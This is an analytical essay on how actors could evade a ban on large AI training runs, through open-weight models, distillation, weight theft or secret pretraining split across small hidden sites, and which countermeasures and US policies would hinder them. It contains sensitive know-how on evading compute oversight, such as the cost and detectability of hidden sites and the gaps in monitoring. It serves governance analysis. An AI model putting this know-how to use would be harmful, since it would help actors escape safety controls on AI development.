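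The argument from scale has weak points. Epoch AI notes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data may explain. Better data would also help an evader with few chips. Rahman's 50% a year, which is only an assumption about a treaty that doesn't exist, could therefore be too low.

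Because a halt stops the frontier from moving, an evader who waits long enough will eventually catch up. Without a halt, the evader's target quickly gets cheaper to reach, but the best models move further ahead in the meantime.

### Private groups, companies and states

A private group would almost always start with an open-weight model. It could afford the cheapest covert run, but that would give it less than a seventh of the training that went into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it can download. It is also the kind of actor most vulnerable to ordinary enforcement. Rahman expects chip registries with location checks, and rewards for whistleblowers, to work well against groups without state backing. If an open model lacks a skill the group needs, distillation is the obvious next step, as long as some provider offers the public a model with that skill.

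A company under domestic rules has little to hide at present, since neither the EU nor California forbids large training runs. It can build on open-weight models openly. If it did want to cheat, it would have little reason to use secret sites, because it could train in its usual data centre and report a lower number without paying extra for dispersal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation and have had no independent technical way to check them. Employees might expose the false report, but a network of hidden sites would carry the same risk.

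Under a ban, the company would find it harder to hide a forbidden run among lawful ones. Dozens of hidden sites would still be a poor choice because, according to Rahman, large purchases by private companies in market economies are easy to detect. Further training of a model it already owns would attract much less attention.

States have the best access to every route. A state with its own frontier developers can use their models and doesn't have to steal any. If a treaty required it to delete a dangerous model, it could secretly keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and no inspector can be sure they have found them all.

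A state is also the actor most able to pretrain in secret, but it would have little reason to use thousands of tiny sites. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A few hundred chips in one protected building would train more efficiently than the same chips scattered over many sites, and fewer people could leak the secret. A state would need to disperse its chips only if inspectors or satellites could find any larger site, and then they would probably have a good chance of finding some of the smaller ones.

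The main deterrent for a state is L. Other countries may respond to a breach with sanctions, a programme of their own or, in the extreme case that Barnett considers, military force. That applies to a hidden training run and probably to further training of a stolen model. The theft alone might bring a milder response, since governments are used to spying on one another.

### When secret pretraining would make sense

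Secret pretraining makes the most sense if every way of copying closes at once. Developers would have to stop selling access to their best models, guard the weights well enough to keep states from stealing them, and publish no new weights. Some of this is plausible. Strong open-weight models come from a few companies, most of them Chinese, and those companies depend on chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

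But older models would remain available. An evader who began from scratch would have to beat the last good open release, which currently means spending tens of millions of dollars or more on dispersed hardware. The old models would become bad enough to justify that expense only after years in which the frontier kept advancing and no new open models were released.

Distrust could matter sooner. A government may not want to use a rival's model in its armed forces or intelligence services, because nobody can yet reliably search a model's weights for hidden behaviour. Further training doesn't fully solve this, since it leaves most of what the model has learned in place. A country with no trusted developer of its own might therefore pay for pretraining even if a better foreign model were free. It could do so openly under present rules and would need secrecy only under a treaty.

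Specialised models are a more practical worry, because an evader can't copy a model that nobody has trained. An evader with unusual data, such as a private collection of biological sequences, may find a general language model a poor starting point. Specialised models can also be dangerous at a smaller scale. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, used almost five times the biological threshold. An evader wouldn't need thousands of sites to train a specialised model, and two might be plenty.

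The remaining motive is a wish to lead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who distilled OpenAI's o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, The Straits Times reports. A developer who wants to lead must eventually do original work. But dispersed pretraining is a bad way to lead while competitors can train openly, because they will have more chips and lose less efficiency to communication. It becomes a way to lead only during a long halt, and even then starting from a copied model gives the evader a large head start.

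### How evaders could combine the routes

An evader would mix these methods, as distillers already do when they train an open-weight student. A stolen model can serve as a teacher that no provider monitors, and a thief who lacks the chips to run many copies of it could distill it into a smaller model. In an early example from Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

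Several actors can also divide the work without any agreement between them. According to Help Net Security, US agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Z.AI also publishes the weights of its GLM models. If the agencies are right, anyone who downloads a recent GLM model may benefit from the outputs of closed American models without opening an account with their developers.

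An evader who insisted on secret pretraining would probably still use an open model to write or select some of its training data. That would reduce the computation needed, perhaps enough for a few sites to handle the run. Defences against copying and against dispersed training therefore overlap more than the list of four routes suggests.

Each extra step brings its own risk. If an evader faces a 20% chance of discovery when it steals a model and an independent 10% chance when it trains the copy further, the overall chance is

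1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

This is still better than a single route with a 50% chance, so combining routes makes sense when each step is fairly safe.

### What evaders have done so far

American export controls, which have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since October 2022, provide a partial test of the argument so far. If the argument is right, developers short of chips should have copied what they could, and many did. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation has significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and reduced their costs. Chinese universities and companies have also trained open-weight Qwen models further on answers from American models.

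Copying models didn't satisfy everyone's demand for chips, and some actors smuggled them. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips out of the United States. At the $25,000 Rahman assumes for an H100, that would buy about 6,400 chips, four times as many as his covert GPT-4-scale training run needs.

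There seems to be no public record of a secret, dispersed training run at the frontier. This is weak evidence that evaders prefer to copy. Export controls restrict who can buy chips, but they let developers train whatever they like on the chips they have. DeepSeek and Moonshot could pretrain openly and publish the results, so they had no reason to spread their chips across hidden sites. Their behaviour shows how companies respond to a shortage of chips, which may differ from how they would respond to a ban on large training runs.

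The known cases are also the easiest to detect. Providers keep records of their customers' queries, and researchers who use open-weight models often publish papers about it. A successful secret run would leave neither kind of evidence. Dispersed training is new as well, and even the largest published run is far below the frontier, so few people can have had the skills to try it in secret.

The more likely a secret training run is to become public, the more strongly the lack of news suggests that none has happened. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that one has taken place. If the public would hear about such a run nine times out of ten, the lack of news should reduce that estimate to about 1%, but if the public would hear only one time in five, it should fall only to about 8%. A network of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting all of them, would be hard to keep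 secret for long, while two sites with a total of 32 chips might never be discovered.

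## How much effort to spend against dispersed training

Governments could make a network of small hidden sites much more expensive to run. How much that would achieve depends on what evaders would do instead.

### The weakest-link argument

When several routes lead to an equally good model, an evader only has to pay for the cheapest one:

evader's cost = min(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4)

Each c is the full cost of one route, including failed attempts and expected penalties. Suppose an adequate model costs $1 million by further training of an open-weight model, $10 million by distillation, $100 million by theft and $1 billion by dispersed pretraining. A programme that doubled the cost of dispersed pretraining would leave the evader's cost at $1 million.

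| Routes already closed | Cheapest remaining route | Evader's cost | Added by doubling the price of dispersed pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open-weight model | $1 million | Nothing |
| Open-weight models | Distillation | $10 million | Nothing |
| Those and distillation | Theft | $100 million | Nothing |
| All three kinds of copying | Dispersed pretraining | $1 billion | $1 billion |

When a government closes one route, evaders move to the next, which limits what the government gains by closing the cheap routes. In this example, ending the use of open-weight models would add only $9 million to the evader's cost, regardless of the cost to everyone else.

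The real routes are less separate than the table suggests. A distiller needs a student model, and an evader without one has to download an open-weight model. If there were no open-weight models, that evader's cost would rise from $1 million to $100 million. Governments could stop new releases, but they can't withdraw the existing models because people already have copies.

Some evaders would also give up instead of switching. The number a measure stops for good is

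evaders on the route × share it blocks × share of those who don't switch

In a hypothetical group of 100 evaders, 98 copy a model and two train one in secret. If a measure blocks a tenth of the copiers and nine-tenths of the blocked copiers switch to another route, it stops about one evader. A measure that blocks half of the secret trainers also stops one, if the blocked trainer has no other route. That condition is fairly plausible, since anyone who chose the most expensive route probably had a reason to reject the others.

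### Routes with different ceilings

The main objection to the weakest-link argument is that routes with different capability ceilings aren't substitutes. The evader can choose only among routes that reach its target, q:

cost(q) = lowest c among routes with a ceiling of at least q

If open-weight models and distillation both fall short of q, the evader in the example pays $100 million regardless of what the government does about those two routes. If nobody has trained the kind of model the evader wants, there is nothing to steal either, so every dollar added to the price of secret pretraining raises the evader's cost.

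This objection is correct, but for general-purpose models it mostly supports better protection of weights. Of the four routes, theft can yield the most capable model, while dispersed pretraining costs billions of dollars and still falls well short of the frontier. The objection supports measures against dispersed training mainly in the few situations that favour secret pretraining, such as a long halt or a specialised model with no original to copy. A specialised model may also be cheap, since training one with 10^23 FLOP would take less than a tenth of the computation used in the run that Rahman prices at $1.6 million.

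### Which countermeasures are worth having

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and states, and by the burden on everyone else. The last column of the table shows whether a measure would also hinder someone who uses a stolen, distilled or fine-tuned model. This column is not part of his ratings.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended | Also hinders users of copied models |
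|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes, if they need many chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Yes, but small teams have few insiders |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Only for the largest models |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes, once inspectors suspect a site |
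| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No | Hardly |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | Hardly |

A chip registry records who owns each chip, who buys it and when it goes out of use. It works especially well against dispersed training, which wastes computation and therefore needs more chips. A smaller run requires a more complete registry. If there were ten million AI chips, a registry that accounted for 99.3% of them would leave 70,000 missing, too few for Rahman's largest run even if one evader had them all. His run at 10^25 FLOP takes only 544 chips, so the registry would have to account for more than 99.99% to rule it out.

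Location checks would show whether registered chips are where their owners claim. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server can't be more than

d = (speed of light × reply time) / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down its location, but the method is better at showing that a chip has left the country than at finding the building it is in. Rahman expects such checks to let authorities track down individual sites, which seems optimistic for sites in the same city. His claim that authorities would be alerted if many chips stopped responding is more plausible.

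He also discusses chips that stop working unless their owners regularly renew a licence. That would hinder anyone with unlicensed chips, whatever they used them for. A related design, called a fixed set, lets chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. Rahman says it would block the communication that dispersed training depends on, but dispersed runs were designed to need very little bandwidth, so the limit would have to be extremely low to affect them. It wouldn't affect someone running a stolen model on one approved group.

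Whistleblower programmes work best against large operations. If each of n people independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^n

That is about 10% for a team of ten and over 99% for a workforce of 500. Running thousands of hidden sites would take at least 500 people, but fine-tuning a stolen model or running two sites would not.

Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial violations 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would do this for breaches of chip export rules. A similar programme for illegal training would need large penalties. California's maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53 would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career.

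The memory threshold is less useful than it first appears and raises costs mainly for mid-sized runs. It reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion, and forces an evader to run about five times as many sites for the same quality. MIRI announced that the change closes the loophole and nearly doubles the evader's costs, but Rahman estimates in a later paper that the increase is roughly half for a run at 10^25 FLOP. His $1.6 million run wouldn't cost any more, because its two sites have 16 H100s each and already meet the limit. His two largest runs wouldn't cost any more either.

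Inspections have a precedent in a nuclear arms control treaty that let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. At that rate, random visits would be almost useless against small computer sites, so inspectors would need tips or purchase records. A single site could provide evidence about the rest of the network. However, training with newer methods can continue when sites drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

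Bandwidth caps would make dispersed training far more expensive if anyone could enforce them. At 30 megabits per second, Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run would cost $119 million instead of $31 million. But regulators can't audit every broadband customer, and an evader with hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site can easily pay for a better connection. A cap strict enough to matter would also slow down ordinary households.

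Monitoring internet traffic looks even less promising. Most traffic is encrypted, so investigators could see only how much data moved and where it went. Rahman's run would send less than 40 megabits per second from each site, below the 57 that the average American connection can upload.

Companies that rent out chips can watch their customers more closely. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and memory use, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Identity checks would also help against evaders who rent chips to run or train copied models, but a customer can divide the work among several providers. The providers would have to share their records to catch that.

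### Where American policy puts its effort

The most recent American proposals mainly target distillation and access to chips.

| Measure | Main target | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Distillation | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation | Approved by a House committee on 22 April; not law by mid-November |
| Sanctions for distillation | Distillation | Threatened in July; none on Chinese developers by mid-October |
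| AI Cyber Defense Act | Distillation | Introduced 22 October and sent to committee |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Weight theft | Introduced 29 September and sent to committee |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Large-scale computing by Chinese and other restricted companies | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Chip Security Act and AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip exports | Lawmakers were trying to add parts of them to the yearly defence bill on 1 December |
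| Ban on open-weight models | Open-weight models | No ban by mid-October |

In the memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, promised to help AI companies identify distillation campaigns and build defences, and to look for ways to punish offenders, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information to detect distillation.

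The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would turn part of this into law. The government would have to identify foreign distillers and the companies that sell them false accounts, and could then impose export controls and sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that this would take five full-time employees and $35 million up to 2031. The office expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

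As introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) counts unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the outputs. The bill would therefore cover even a foreign developer that used its own name and a valid account but broke those terms. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

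FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that China gets around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own, and that the bill would close this loophole. Chip controls probably do make distillation more attractive, but they aren't the only reason for it, since xAI distilled OpenAI's models without facing any such controls. Closing the loophole also wouldn't force Chinese developers to start from nothing, because they would still have their existing models and could pay people to write training examples.

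The US government has been slower to punish distillers than to accuse them. In July, a senior official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions at about the same time. But the seven companies that the Commerce Department added to its Entity List on 23 November were Southeast Asian, and included Megaspeed, a data centre company that officials suspected of smuggling chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the move as part of a dispute over chip exports.

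The AI Cyber Defense Act would add only voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Proposals to protect weights are modest too, although theft could yield a more capable model than distillation or open-weight fine-tuning. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or used a model from a company that had. They would have to report how they prevent theft of weights and recertify the information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have to report any acute risk to national security within 72 hours. The government would learn more about thefts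 and weak defences, but the reporting rules wouldn't require companies to meet any particular level of security.

The November chip rule goes furthest. Chinese companies could previously rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop them from using such rentals to get around export controls. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide a restricted company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

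This rule matters for dispersed training because it adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the links can be digital, so a customer can't stay below the limit by splitting its work among a provider's connected sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers anyone who trains or provides models for a restricted company. Even chips already installed abroad may need a new licence if the data centre starts serving such a company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

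The limit is still high. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would perform almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP in four and a half months, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company could also rent from several unconnected operators, none of which would know the total. But the rule makes large-scale chip use harder for almost any purpose, so evaders can't escape it simply by switching from pretraining to a copied model.

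The same rule formally removes an export classification that the Biden administration created for model weights in January 2025. The government had never enforced it, so removing it changes little in practice, but the removal leaves American export policy more focused on chips than on the models trained on them.

A single decision about lawful chip sales can affect China's computing power far more than a search for hidden sites. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, whereas Rahman's largest dispersed run would need about 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped by that May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

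### The dispute over open weights

An open-weight model is the cheapest route for most evaders, so the weakest-link argument seems to favour restricting new open-weight releases. The more than 70 companies that wrote to policymakers in July 2026 oppose such restrictions. Shepard and Eastland reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected a ban but called for testing.

A ban would have a limited effect on evaders because existing models would remain available and the strongest new ones come mostly from Chinese companies. The United States could forbid Americans to use those models, but that would mainly harm law-abiding businesses. The New Indian Express reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its latest product on a Chinese open model.

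Testing before release is a better fit because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. A developer could hold back models with dangerous skills and release the rest. This would work only if the developer or its government could stop a release after a bad result, and American rules can't guarantee that for a Chinese model. Both sides of the debate over open weights also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while companies that build on free ones want the supply to continue.

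### Measuring the harm before making costly rules

Sokhansanj warns against adopting expensive or far-reaching rules on distillation before anyone knows how much it contributes to dangerous capabilities. He wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to find out whether distillation improves those capabilities or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. If they do, restricting distillation would do little for safety.

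Sokhansanj's main worry is a new property right in models' answers. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, open-source software and published research. A right to stop others from learning from the models' answers would strengthen the largest companies and could keep legitimate open models off the market. He would rather target false accounts and attempts to get around bans. He also wants to protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information about attacks. He accepts that sanctions may be useful, but thinks they may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

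This criticism applies to only part of the Model Theft Act. The Act would cost the government about $7 million a year, and much of it targets the false accounts that Sokhansanj wants to stop. But it would also treat a breach of terms against training on outputs as an attack, even if nobody had used a false account. He objects that if every breach of terms counts as theft, the idea of theft has no limit. The criticism applies more strongly to property rights in outputs or a ban on open weights, since both would affect many people who have nothing to do with evasion.

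Waiting for proof of harm is harder to justify with dispersed training than with distillation, because researchers can test the effect of distillation directly, while a successful secret run may leave no public evidence. Governments can, however, follow the runs that volunteers and companies publish, which show what is technically possible before an evader does it in secret. They can also weigh the burden of each measure, as Sokhansanj does. Rewards for whistleblowers need less evidence than a limit on everyone's internet speed because they burden few honest people.

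### When to start

Under present law, there is a strong case for putting little effort into countering dispersed training. Neither the EU nor California bans large runs, and anyone who wants a capable model can get one more cheaply by copying. Rahman himself calls the extra cost of dispersal "economically unpalatable" today. Heim and Pilz argued that decentralised training wasn't yet a nightmare for policymakers.

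The argument for starting early is that some measures take years. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters for counting operations would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in early 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. The meters needn't take up much of a chip. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together equal about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Chips already have counters, but their makers designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them.

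Older chips would remain a problem for years. Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add location checks or licensing to most chips already sold, and an evader could combine those chips with newer ones in the same run. But some checks don't need new hardware. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips.

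Ansari adds that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make the most advanced chips, which may soon end. That is a good reason to begin research, but it doesn't guarantee that the research will succeed. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take about 420 times less in five and a half years, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform that in less than three weeks. Under the 1.5-fold yearly fall that Rahman assumes for a treaty, it would still take about 10^24 FLOP. Meters are therefore much more useful if governments also slow progress in training methods.

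Early spending works like insurance. Suppose research on these features costs $200 million, and there is a 5% chance that governments will adopt a ban that needs them. The research is worthwhile if having the features ready would be worth more than $4 billion if a ban came. Someone who thinks only a ban can prevent a catastrophe would easily accept that figure, but someone who expects no ban would see little reason to fund the research.

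A registry is easier to justify because it also helps catch smugglers and find large clusters running stolen models. Every year of unrecorded sales adds to the chips inspectors would later have to trace. Governments could begin with purchase records and cloud providers' customer data, which don't require new chips. They could also leave the memory threshold in a draft treaty until they need it, which would take almost no effort.

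How much to spend therefore depends heavily on the rules. Measures that work only against dispersed training deserve very little money under reporting duties, but would deserve much more under a ban, particularly if developers also protected their weights well and stopped publishing new ones. Governments can't wait until a ban takes effect to find the chips, though, because evaders could buy and hide them during negotiations.

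Published dispersed training runs would give some warning. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and if the largest dispersed runs keep growing 20-fold a year, one will reach 10^25 FLOP about a year later, long before chips with built-in meters could be common.
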